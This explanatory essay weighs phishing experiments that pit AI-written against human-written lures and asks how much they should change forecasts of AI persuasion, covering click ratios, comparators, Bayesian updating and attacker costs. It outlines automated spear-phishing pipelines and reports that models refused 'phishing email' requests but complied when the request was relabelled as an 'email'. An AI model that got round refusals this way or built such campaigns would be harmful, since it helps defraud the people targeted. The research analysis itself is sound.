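# How much phishing experiments should change forecasts of AI persuasion

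## What phishing experiments measure and what a forecast needs

Phishing means sending someone a deceptive message to get them to click a link, give up a password or send money. The sender usually poses as someone the recipient has reason to trust, such as a bank or an employer. Email is the most familiar channel, but Martin Shelton notes in *Ask a security trainer* (2026), Freedom of the Press Foundation's advice column for journalists, that attackers also use phone and video calls, text messages and QR codes. Phishing is much older than large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have tried to find out what these models add to it by sending people phishing messages written by AI and by humans and counting how many fall for them.

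Commentators often cite the results of phishing experiments as evidence about more than email fraud. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, intends or does through communication, and manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Phishing is a form of manipulation, so a model that gets better at phishing may also be getting better at persuading people to make a bad investment or abandon a political opinion. Whether it is depends on transfer, which is how far success at one task predicts success at another. The inference also depends on what the experimenters counted and what they compared it with.

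### From delivery to loss

Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 emails to office workers. Each one warns that the recipient's mailbox is full and will stop accepting mail at six o'clock unless they sign in. The lure is the text and pretext of such a message. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written phishing, divides phishing content into a pretext (here the full mailbox), a requested action (signing in), cues that press the reader to comply (the deadline) and a means of taking that action, usually a link.

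Spam filters stop 4,000 of these 10,000 emails, and the other 6,000 arrive. Of the people who receive one, 300 click the link. The click rate, the share of recipients who open the link, is then 5% of emails delivered but only 3% of emails sent, so a click rate is hard to interpret without knowing which total it uses. The link opens a copy of the company's sign-in page. Some visitors see a browser warning or notice the odd address and leave, while 60 enter a username and password, a step known as credential submission. The criminal tries all 60 passwords. Many of the accounts also require a code from the owner's phone, and the criminal gets into 12. The criminal then tries to turn access into money, perhaps by changing the bank details on an invoice. A bank or a wary colleague stops most of these attempts, but three companies lose money.

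The figures are invented, but the structure is general. Losses are the product of the rates at every stage:

10,000 × 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 3

A lure that doubled the clicks would double the losses only if the extra 300 people were as likely as the first 300 to type in a password, and if the later steps of the fraud succeeded as often as before. For instance, the criminal would need time to work through twice as many accounts, and the bank would have to be as easy to fool as before.

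Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, traced most of this course for real attacks, from the launch of the fake website to fraudulent transactions, using a large financial company's records. Few researchers can get such records, and none may steal from the people they study, so field experiments tend to stop once someone clicks or, sometimes, enters a password. Other experiments show people emails and ask how suspicious each one looks, or what they would do on receiving it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) takes this approach and treats stated intentions and clicks in the field as different measures. This distinction is often overlooked. Chen and colleagues found that research on AI phishing mainly assesses whether the text resembles plausible phishing, and fewer studies measure whether anyone clicked, disclosed something or paid.

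### Comparing one lure with another

The mailbox email is generic phishing, in which every recipient gets the same message. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient, perhaps by mentioning a project they work on or a conference they attended. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites a Barracuda Networks estimate that spear phishing accounts for 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells email security, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they explain why researchers care about tailoring. Tailoring requires research on each target, which a language model with a search engine can do much faster than a person.

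An experimenter can test whether one phishing lure works better than another by randomly assigning employees to receive one of the two, then comparing click rates. This is usually done in a simulated campaign, in which an organisation sends harmless phishing emails to real inboxes, mostly as staff training. Both lures go out over the same days from equally credible addresses, and each link carries a code that shows which email led to the click.

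The random draw matters because some people are more careful with email than others. If the experimenter sent tailored lures to people with a public profile and generic lures to everyone else, a gap in click rates might come from differences between the people rather than the emails. A random draw spreads careful and careless people across both groups, so that apart from chance the groups differ only in the lure they receive.

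Chance can still strongly affect the results. If 12% of one group and 4% of the other click, and each group has 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 15 percentage points, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval is roughly 5.6 to 10.4 points.

Even a very large sample, however, cannot show how often clicks lead to losses or whether results from university staff apply to the general public. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, says that a sound experiment with a badly chosen outcome gives "a credible answer to the wrong question".

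### The comparator decides the size of the uplift

Every such experiment compares the AI lure with another lure, the comparator. The click ratio is the AI lure's click rate divided by the comparator's. A ratio of 1 means people clicked on both at the same rate.

An experiment could randomly assign people to four groups. One group would receive a generic email, and the other three would receive tailored emails written respectively by an AI, a novice and an expert in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information.

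| Lure | Click rate (of emails delivered) | Click ratio of the AI lure to this one |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 4% | 3.0 |
| Tailored by a novice | 12% | 1.0 |
| Tailored by an AI | 12% | – |
| Tailored by an expert | 16% | 0.75 |

A journalist could correctly report from this table that AI triples the success of phishing, that AI phishes no better than a beginner, or that human experts still beat AI by a third, because each claim compares the same AI lure with a different baseline.

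The comparison with the generic email has a further problem, because the AI's email differs in being tailored as well as in being written by an AI. Tailoring explains the whole gap in this example, since a human novice who tailors also gets 12%. Isolating what the AI contributes as a writer requires a comparison email with the same degree of tailoring. The generic email is still the right comparison for a spammer who has only ever sent generic email and could not tailor thousands of messages by hand. For that spammer, AI triples the clicks. A novice who already tailors by hand gains no clicks from the AI, though it may save them a lot of time, and an expert would lose a quarter of their clicks by handing over the writing.

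"Uplift", the common word for what AI adds, hides these differences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents how loosely people use it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute reserves it for what bad actors might do with AI, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. The paper proposes that a well-scoped claim specify the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the human outcome, the period and what the effect is relative to. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, which would let readers work out the uplift they care about. Here, persuasion uplift means how much more influence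 a person or group can exert with AI than without it, and each claim must specify what "without it" means. Published click ratios disagree, and some of the disagreement may come simply from the choice of comparator.

### Success, cost and harm

Forecasts about AI and phishing can concern different quantities. One is success per message, the chance that a given email gets a given person to do what the sender wants. Click rates are the most direct evidence of this chance, which is the closest thing to persuasive skill that a phishing experiment measures.

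A forecast also needs the cost per attempt, which can fall even if the success rate per message doesn't change. Suppose a tailored email takes $5 worth of a criminal's time and one in a thousand ends in a theft. The criminal breaks even only if the average theft brings in $5,000, and so will leave most ordinary people alone. If AI cuts the cost to five cents, the break-even point falls to $50, and many more people become worth attacking even though the emails are no more convincing. The essay *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* predicts both changes, but the quantity could rise even if the quality did not.

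Total harm is a third quantity, and the furthest from the experiments. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build it from four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues compare each factor with a baseline world in which attackers get negligible help from AI. They distinguish "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. Even a perfect phishing experiment can help estimate only part of one factor, because a click is only one step in a successful attempt. Murray and colleagues had to estimate AI's effect on the factors from the judgement of experts and of language models playing the part of experts, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

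Crime statistics also show that the number of incidents can be a poor guide to the amount of harm. The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Nearly a fifth of the complaints concerned phishing or spoofing (faking a sender's identity), according to SecurityWeek, but investment scams accounted for the largest losses, at $8.6 billion according to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3. Business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account to redirect payments, came next at $3 billion. A phishing email can start a fraud that is recorded under another category, but a count of phishing emails still wouldn't show whether total losses were rising or falling.

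### What it means to update a forecast

A forecast attaches a probability, in numbers or words, to a statement about the future. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes forecasts in a fixed vocabulary of likelihood. In January 2024, NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which NCSC published in May 2025, calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques. NCSC also expects novice criminals to gain "from a low base". The 2025 assessment does not cover influence operations. Phishing results are fairly direct evidence about cyber attacks, but using them to forecast how well AI will change people's opinions requires an argument that they transfer.

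An update is the change in a forecast that a piece of evidence justifies. Its size depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the forecast's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to the claim that AI writes better tailored phishing emails than skilled humans do, and an experiment then finds that tailored AI emails beat a generic email. This result should barely change the forecast, because tailored emails would probably beat a generic one whoever wrote them. Say the result had a 95% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. In 200 imaginary worlds, half with superior AI writers and half without, the AI email would win in 95 of the first hundred and 90 of the second. The claim is true in 95 of those 185 worlds, so the forecast should rise from 50% to about 51%.

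If the AI's email is instead compared with one tailored by an expert, the AI might win in 80 of the hundred worlds where the claim is true and in only 20 of the hundred where it is false. A win would then raise the forecast from 50% to 80%.

How much a result should change a forecast also depends on how confident the forecaster already was. Someone who was 95% sure of the claim would rise only to about 99% after the same win over the expert, and would fall to 83% after a defeat. Someone who has shared the NCSC's near-certainty since January 2024 already expected AI to help with phishing, so one more demonstration should change their forecast little. A reader who thought chatbots could manage only clumsy spam should revise much more.

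People who have read the same experiments disagree about how much to update. Those who favour a large update think AI lures have caught up with those of human experts, so forecasts of AI persuasion should rise substantially. Those who favour a moderate update think the experiments mostly show that AI has made tailoring cheap, so forecasts of cost and volume should move much further than forecasts of persuasive skill. Those who favour a small update doubt that poor writing was what held fraud back, and expect better lures to change little.

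## The case for a large update: AI lures caught up with expert writers

In 2023, three teams compared AI lures with lures by skilled human writers, and the human lures did better each time. By early 2025, one of these teams had found that AI performed as well as an expert, and another had found that it performed better. People who favour a large update consider this the most important result in the field, because experts in social engineering are about the best manipulators most people will ever encounter by email.

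The main proponents are Hoxhunt and a group around Fred Heiding of Harvard Kennedy School that includes Simon Lermen and the security writer Bruce Schneier. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, so it has an interest in alarming results. In their 2024 essay *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, Heiding, Schneier and Arun Vishwanath expected language models to surpass human ability "within the coming years". Hoxhunt announced in April 2025 that its AI had done so.

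A later field study conflicts with these results. In the 2026 experiment by Czybik and colleagues, with about 7,700 people at a university, 10.0% of recipients clicked on AI-tailored emails, compared with 24.2% for human-tailored emails.

### Human writers win in 2023

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, describe a 2023 experiment with 112 people, whom they recruited through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Each recruit answered four questions about hobbies, shopping and email habits in return for a $5 gift card, and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". Recruits often named Starbucks among the brands they bought, so the researchers built every lure around it. They assigned each person at random to one of four emails:

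- an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers, as a control
- a $25 gift card offer that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from a one-sentence request
- a gift card offer that the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, Vishwanath's rules for making an email credible, relevant to its recipient and familiar in the way it works
- an offer that GPT-4 wrote with guidance from the same rules.

Anyone who had not clicked after three days got the same email again. Only 77 of the 112 participants later answered the researchers' follow-up and claimed their reward. The researchers suspected that many of the others rarely checked their email, so they calculated each click rate twice, once for everyone and once without the people who showed no activity.

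| Lure | Click rate, all recruits | Click rate, active recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Expert rules | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with expert rules | 43% | 81% |

On either count, the handwritten lure easily beat GPT-4's. GPT-4 did much better with expert guidance, but how much better depends on what one assumes about the inactive people, who were nearly half of those sent that version. The handwritten lure also had advantages besides its prose, because the researchers had added a logo, the recipient's name and the university's name, while GPT-4 had left out the university.

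IBM's test in the same year had a closer result. IBM's social engineers, led by Stephanie Carruthers, tried one email of each kind on the staff of a global healthcare company. Theirs invited employees to complete a survey about a real wellness programme, which they had found through a blog post. ChatGPT wrote its email from five prompts, posing as a human resources manager and using the subject line "Unlock your Future: Limited Advancements at Company X". According to SecurityWeek, each email went to 800 people. Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* (2023) gives click rates of 14% for the human email and 11% for ChatGPT's, a click ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to about 6 percentage points, so the two emails may have been equally effective.

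Hoxhunt had the largest sample. It gave its social engineers and ChatGPT the same brief and one afternoon to write phishing emails, then sent four plain-text emails by each to a total of 53,127 users of its training platform. The human emails got clicks from 4.2% of recipients and ChatGPT's from 2.9%, a ratio of 0.69. Hoxhunt ran the test before the release of GPT-4 and expected the gap to close.

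### AI draws level

Heiding's group tried again in autumn 2024, this time with a tool that automated almost the whole attack. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, again mostly through universities, and asked only for their affiliation and field of work. For each person in the AI groups, the tool then went through four steps:

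1. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched Google for the person and read what it found, usually stopping after two to five sources.
2. It compiled a profile of the person's interests, projects and colleagues.
3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from the profile, following a template of more than 2,000 characters that included established persuasion techniques.
4. The tool sent the email with a link unique to the recipient and recorded any click.

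Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email". A sample lure the tool addressed to one of the researchers praises their recent paper on phishing detection and invites them to collaborate on a project about AI and cyber threats, with an application deadline a few days away.

The researchers again randomly assigned people to four groups. The tool worked alone for one group, while for another a researcher could correct the profile or the text before the email went out. For the expert group, the researchers wrote an invitation to become a research assistant by hand. The control group received a spam email about a $320 workshop, toned down to get through spam filters.

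The click rates were 12% for the control, 54% for the expert email, 54% for the AI alone and 56% for the AI with human edits. The edits seem to have made little difference. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in that group, but three quarters of these changes affected only one or a few words. The automated research produced accurate and useful profiles in 88% of cases and profiled the wrong person in only 4%.

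*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of this experiment and reports the same four click rates. The later date may make the result look newer than it is, since a 2024 model wrote the lures.

Hoxhunt had by then replaced its ChatGPT prompts with an AI agent, a program that carries out several steps towards a goal by itself. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) describes two rounds of testing, with the agent sending 70,000 emails in each. In November 2024, 2.1% of users clicked on the agent's emails, compared with 2.3% for the company's red team, the staff who play the part of attackers. The agent was better than the red team at fooling novices but worse at fooling people with more training. In March 2025, 2.78% of users clicked on the agent's emails, compared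 with 2.25% for the red team, and the agent did at least as well as the red team with users at every skill level. According to Hoxhunt, AI went from 31% less effective than humans in 2023 to 24% more effective in 2025.

### The trend argument

| Test | AI system | AI click rate | Human click rate | Click ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, short prompt | 30–44% | 69–79% | 0.43–0.56 |
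| IBM, 2023 | ChatGPT, five prompts | 11% | 14% | 0.79 |
| Hoxhunt, 2023 | ChatGPT, one brief | 2.9% | 4.2% | 0.69 |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web research | 54% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Hoxhunt, November 2024 | AI agent | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.91 |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | AI agent | 2.78% | 2.25% | 1.24 |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | Local open models with web research | 10.0% | 24.2% | 0.41 |

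Without the table's last row, AI appears to improve steadily, which is roughly how people described its progress in 2025. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* cited IBM's test to confirm that AI had started out behind, then followed Hoxhunt's series until AI overtook humans.

Besides the evidence that AI lures caught up with those of expert writers, the argument for a large update assumes that models have kept improving and that people have not become better at resisting lures at the same pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and today's best models are far more capable. Heiding and colleagues wrote in 2024 that human minds were as easy to exploit as they had been 20 years earlier. If both assumptions hold, AI lures have probably overtaken those of experts by now.

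Supporters of a large update also infer that AI has become more persuasive in general, which assumes that skill at phishing transfers to other kinds of persuasion. Heiding and colleagues make this connection too, writing that as models advance, "their capabilities of persuasion will likely also increase".

Heiding's group also projected results for 2025 by drawing a straight line through the results of the 2023 and 2024 experiments. This is a weak basis for a forecast because a straight line fits any two points.

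The researchers had some evidence of improvement besides clicks. After the 2024 experiment, they graded the AI's emails by how much of each one they would have wanted to change. They would have left 71% alone, compared with 25% of the AI emails from 2023. The other 75% from 2023 had needed changes to be credible, relevant or both. This looks like a big improvement, but the researchers were grading their own tool's output. The 2023 percentages are also all multiples of 25, so they may come from as few as four emails.

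### What else changed between the tests

The trend argument attributes the rise in the click ratio to better models, but in both series the experimenters also changed several other things.

The largest change between the 2023 and 2024 Harvard experiments was in tailoring. GPT-4 wrote one email for its whole group in 2023, which is why Czybik and colleagues class that experiment as generic phishing. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a separate email for each person, using a profile that GPT-4 was not given. Among recipients who explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. GPT-4 might have done much better in 2023 with the same kind of profile.

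The prompts changed too. GPT-4 had worked from a single sentence, while the 2024 template came from extensive testing and drew on the V-Triad, the rules that the human experts used. Its closest equivalent in 2023 is therefore GPT-4 with expert rules, which got clicks from 43% of all recruits. The rise from 43% to 54% is 11 percentage points, less than half the 24-point rise from GPT-4's unaided 30%. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath seem to have thought that AI with expert help was already about as good as the experts in 2023. They wrote in an essay that 60% of participants fell for AI phishing and called this comparable to expert results, and only the group with both GPT-4 and expert rules had a click rate near 60%.

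The expert lures also got weaker. Among all recruits, the gap between expert and AI shrank from 39 points in 2023 to zero in 2024, and 15 of those points came from a fall in the experts' click rate, from 69% to 54%. The new expert email had no logo and no gift card. It offered a chance to work as a research assistant, which may appeal to fewer people than free coffee.

The 2024 tie is uncertain, both because each group had only about 25 people and because some of the expert emails had a formatting mistake. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the last 25 words of the message became part of the link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). If the oversized link attracted clicks, as the researchers thought possible, the AI emails would have beaten correctly formatted expert emails. With so few people, though, the difference could easily be luck.

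There may also have been a ceiling on the click rates. Only 60 of the 101 recruits either clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Suppose the other 41 never read the emails and made up the same share of each of the four groups. Then about 45 people in the three groups with expert or AI lures would have read one, and 41 people in those groups clicked. If nearly everyone who read a lure clicked on it, the experiment could not easily have shown that one writer, human or AI, was better than another.

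Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out a different weakness in Hoxhunt's series, which is that the AI's click rate never rose above its 2023 level. It was 2.9% in 2023 and 2.78% in March 2025, while the red team's rate fell from 4.2% to 2.25%. In this sense, AI took the lead because the red team's click rate fell. If the red team had kept its 2023 rate, the final ratio of the AI's click rate to the red team's would have been 0.66, slightly worse for AI than in 2023.

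Hoxhunt replies that the relative figures are more informative, since its method changed between 2023 and 2024. This argument has some merit. People on the platform get regular practice at spotting phishing, so later emails may have faced a more wary audience, and if training makes people equally wary of human and AI lures, the click ratio stays the same. But training may not affect both equally. Users receive a simulated phishing email about every ten days, according to Hoxhunt's annual *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026). After dozens of these, they may have learned to recognise the habits of Hoxhunt's own writers, which would have given a new AI agent an advantage just because it was unfamiliar.

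The agent also had information that ChatGPT lacked in 2023, such as the recipient's role and country. One of its two tasks was to make a human-written phishing email more effective, so part of its success may be due to the red team it was competing with.

The rise from November 2024 to March 2025 is the best evidence in either series. The red team's click rate hardly changed, while the agent's rose by about a third. The agent sent 70,000 emails in each round, too many for chance to explain an increase this large. Hoxhunt was refining the agent's prompts as well as its models during those months, so the models may not account for the whole increase, but the system clearly improved.

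Criminals can use better prompts and web research too, so a supporter of the large update could rightly say that the source of the improvement matters little for a forecast of what AI phishing can do now. It does matter for the trend. Giving a model access to web research may improve its lures a great deal, but that gain can only happen once. If such additions produced most of the improvement between 2023 and 2025, better models may bring much less improvement over the next two years.

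To separate the causes, an experimenter would keep the recipients, prompts and research the same and change only the model. Heiding's group did something close to this in 2024, but without human recipients. They had five models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write emails to 50 invented people using the same template, then asked Claude how likely each email was to be AI-written. Claude recognised GPT-3.5's emails more easily than those of newer models. Newer models therefore seem to write more like people, but the experiment couldn't measure whether this gets more clicks.

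### Whether the series support each other

The best reply to these objections is that the two series agree despite having different faults. Heiding's group studied a small number of university recruits who had signed up to receive emails, while Hoxhunt studied tens of thousands of employees trained to spot phishing. Neither the formatting mistake at Harvard nor the training at Hoxhunt can explain both results. Czybik and colleagues also cite some support from a field experiment by Bethany and others with 9,129 people at a university, in which AI emails that seemed to come from inside the institution did as well as human ones.

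This reply makes it likely that AI lures have improved at least somewhat since 2023. But between their early and late rounds, both teams gave the AI more information about its targets and more elaborate instructions, and those changes alone could explain the rise in both series. IBM's single test in 2023 adds little here, because it can show where AI started but not how fast it improved.

In the 2026 study, Czybik and colleagues' system also searched the web for each recipient and wrote individual emails, yet its click ratio was only 0.41, so web research and tailoring were not enough to match human writers. One explanation is that model quality matters a great deal. Czybik and colleagues ran open models on their own hardware, because they assumed a careful criminal would avoid commercial services, and they did not try advanced prompting. They describe their result as a conservative lower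 bound and suggest that more capable models might do better. This explanation fits the case for a large update, since models have become more capable.

The other explanation is that the human-written emails were easier to match in 2024. Czybik and colleagues' human writers tailored their emails to individual recipients, whereas the Harvard experts sent one email to their whole group. On this reading, AI had caught up with a good template but not with an expert who researches each target. Testing a leading current model against human writers who tailor every email would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model won, the case for a large update would be much stronger.

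Hoxhunt's latest report (Baker and Cartier, 2026) covers how often AI turns up in real attacks, which is closer to a measure of adoption than of skill. It has no new comparison of AI and human click rates, so it does not settle the matter. In November 2025, 4% of the phishing emails in Hoxhunt's sample showed signs of AI, such as the tidy labels that language models tend to leave in a web page's code. The share rose to 56% in December and fell to 40% in January 2026. Most of the emails with these signs were polished versions of familiar mass emails. Where criminals had tried to tailor emails automatically, the results were often poor, and some arrived with the text "##victimdomain##" where the name of the recipient's organisation should have been.

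## The case for a moderate update: AI makes tailoring cheap, not more persuasive

Supporters of a moderate update expect cheap tailoring to multiply the number of attacks, but doubt that AI tailors emails better than people do. Their main evidence is a field experiment that Czybik and colleagues presented in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, summarizes the conclusion as "AI removes the cost."

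### Tailored emails for a whole university

The experiment covered 7,741 staff addresses at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Czybik and colleagues found public information about the owners of 4,010 of these addresses, and only these people could receive tailored emails. The AI system wrote them in four steps:

1. It searched Google for the address and downloaded the text of the first five results.
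2. One language model picked out whatever each page contained about the person, and another combined the extracts into a profile.
3. A third model read the profile and chose the most suitable sender from a list of 12 invented people, who supposedly worked for outside bodies such as a conference or a training programme.
4. A version of the third model, which the team had trained further on sample emails, wrote a short message from that sender with a link.

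Most of the emails were typical university messages, such as conference invitations and requests to collaborate. The team read every email before it went out, but removed only four.

Of the other three groups, one received human-tailored emails and two received generic ones. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human-tailored emails, spending five minutes reading about each person on five websites and two minutes writing. The researcher had the same information and invented senders as the AI. One generic email was a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, and the other was a password-reset message based on a template from the university's earlier phishing exercises.

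| Lure | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a human | 100 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 2,166 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% rate for AI tailoring is a share of emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it is 10.4%.

The two generic emails did about equally well, so using an AI to write a mass email had no visible benefit. The click rate for AI-tailored emails was about two and a half times that for generic ones, but tailoring explains only part of this gap, because people with public information available about them also clicked more on generic emails. The researcher's emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI-tailored ones. That rate comes from only 100 emails by one writer, with a 95% confidence interval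 of about 17% to 34%, but even the bottom of this range is well above the AI's rate. These results fit the moderate view closely, since the AI gained from tailoring and a person tailored better.

### Longer profiles got fewer clicks

If AI could use personal data to make emails more persuasive, people with more information online should have been easier to fool. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of AI-tailored emails into three roughly equal groups by profile length. Recipients with the shortest profiles clicked on 12.7% of delivered emails, compared with 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for those with the longest profiles.

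Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop in clicks to how the models used the profiles. They suggest that a model given only a few facts about someone repeated them in a short, specific email, while a model given a long profile paraphrased more and drifted from the subject, so the recipient saw fewer familiar details. Some measurements support this explanation. In the group with the longest profiles, 70% of emails had little or no overlap between the most common words of the email and those of the profile, compared with 62% and 65% in the other groups. But this difference is small compared with the halving of the click rate it is meant to explain. The share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email hardly differed, with a median of 17% for the longest profiles and 18% for the others.

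The recipients may have differed. People with long public profiles are probably more senior and may get so many invitations from strangers that another one doesn't interest them. They do not seem to have been more careful with email in general. Some people in each group received a generic password warning instead, and 10 of 183 clicked in the group with the longest profiles, the same as in the group with the shortest. But ten clicks per group are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and people can be wary of invitations without being wary of password warnings.

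On either explanation, collecting more data about each person did not help this attacker. Cheap research made it possible to tailor messages to thousands of people, but the benefit seems to have come from the first few facts about each person. This is a reason not to assume that AI phishing will keep getting more persuasive as models gather more information about targets.

### One lure for a whole company

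Tailoring an email to an organisation takes even less work, because everyone there can get the same one. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of tailoring in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, sending more than 71,000 emails to staff at three companies, mostly in Europe. Nearly half tested QR codes. Another 18,360 carried a lure written with help from the free version of ChatGPT in early 2024.

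The researchers gave ChatGPT each company's recent LinkedIn posts, press releases and, where available, employee reviews from a job website. Over five prompts, ChatGPT identified topics the company cared about and wrote an invitation to a staff survey on one of them. The researchers added company logos and a button leading to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. For comparison, other employees received a standard phishing email without AI text, which warned that their account was blocked until they set up multi-factor authentication.

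| Company | AI survey invitation | Standard account warning |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 44% (8 of 18) | 10% (2 of 21) |
| Medium | 21% (125 of 589) | 2% (12 of 567) |
| Very large | 2.8% (499 of 17,753) | 5.3% (936 of 17,751) |

These click rates are percentages of emails sent. Weinz and colleagues instead divide clicks by the number of people who opened the email, which gives higher figures, such as 31.5% rather than 21% for the survey invitation at the medium-sized company.

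The AI email got ten times as many clicks as the standard one at the medium-sized company and about half as many at the very large one. Neither result should be attributed to the AI's writing, because the two emails told different stories. Staff at the medium-sized company already used multi-factor authentication, so the standard email's demand to set it up probably made little sense to them. Weinz and colleagues suggest that the AI email's survey on company policy may have meant little to staff at the very large company, a multinational where jobs varied widely. Because the stories differed, they declined to compare the two emails statistically.

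The study is better evidence about the effort phishing takes than about how persuasive AI is. Weinz and colleagues used a free chatbot and public web pages to get 243 employees of the multinational to enter their passwords. The study also shows how much a lure's success depends on suiting its audience, which is hard to achieve with one email for nearly 18,000 people. An attacker who can write to each person separately can avoid this problem.

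### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues' system took about 50 hours to process all 4,010 people on a single graphics processor. At $2 an hour to rent the processor, plus $20 for web searches, the total was about $120, or 3 cents per email. A human-tailored email took seven minutes, which costs $3.50 if the writer's time is worth $30 an hour. Dividing by the click rates for delivered emails gives the cost of a click:

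AI: $0.03 ÷ 0.104 ≈ $0.29

human: $3.50 ÷ 0.242 ≈ $14

The person's emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's but over a hundred times as expensive. For $120, an attacker could have the AI write to all 4,010 people and expect about 400 clicks. The same money would buy 34 human-tailored emails and about eight clicks. Measured by clicks per dollar, AI provides a large persuasion uplift even though each of its messages is less persuasive. This would hold even if the assumed wage were much lower, since the human writer would have to work for about 60 cents an hour to match the AI's cost per click.

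Cost per click is the wrong measure for an attacker with a short list of valuable targets. Someone trying to get into this university, for example, can't simply find more people to email. Writing to all 4,010 by hand would take 468 hours and cost about $14,000, but it should produce around 960 clicks instead of 400. The extra 560 clicks would cost about $25 each, which is worthwhile if a click is worth more than that. AI should therefore make the least difference to targets who were already worth a criminal's time, and the most to ordinary employees and small firms.

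Generic phishing costs almost nothing per message, while AI tailoring costs 3 cents. A hundred tailored emails cost $3 and get about six more clicks than a hundred generic ones, which is roughly 50 cents per extra click. The cost per click gained from tailoring is somewhat higher, because tailoring does not account for all six.

The 3 cents cover only research and writing. Criminals also have to get their emails delivered, and mail providers block addresses that send too many. Heiding and colleagues estimate that buying new domain names to avoid this adds about one cent per email. Weinz and colleagues spent only $13 on a server and a domain name for the smallest company, but Gmail sent their test emails to the junk folder and Google blocked their sign-in page. They needed the company to approve the sender and Google to lift the block, neither of which a criminal could count on.

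Tailored wording may help phishing emails get past filters, because no two messages are the same. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. They note, however, that the invented senders' names recurred across the campaign and could have made it detectable.

### Where "up to 50 times" the profit comes from

Heiding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cost from their 2024 experiment, but their claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is much better known. That figure compares profit per hour of a criminal's time, so its closeness to the ratio between $14 and 29 cents is a coincidence. It also depends on assumptions that deserve scrutiny.

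Heiding and colleagues' AI emails cost about four cents each. To estimate the cost of doing the same work by hand, two of the Harvard researchers stood in for experienced criminals and researched and wrote to four targets themselves, according to the team's journal article. They took an average of 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research. That is almost five times as long as the Braunschweig researcher took, mainly because they tried to collect as much information as their AI tool did, while the Braunschweig researcher stopped after five minutes. At $30 an hour, a human-tailored email would cost $17 based on the Harvard timing, compared with $3.50 based on the Braunschweig timing. The cost of tailoring by hand therefore depends heavily on how thorough one assumes the criminal to be.

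The profit calculation can be written as follows:

profit per hour = (payoff × click rate × share of clicks that pay − cost per email) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage in an ordinary job

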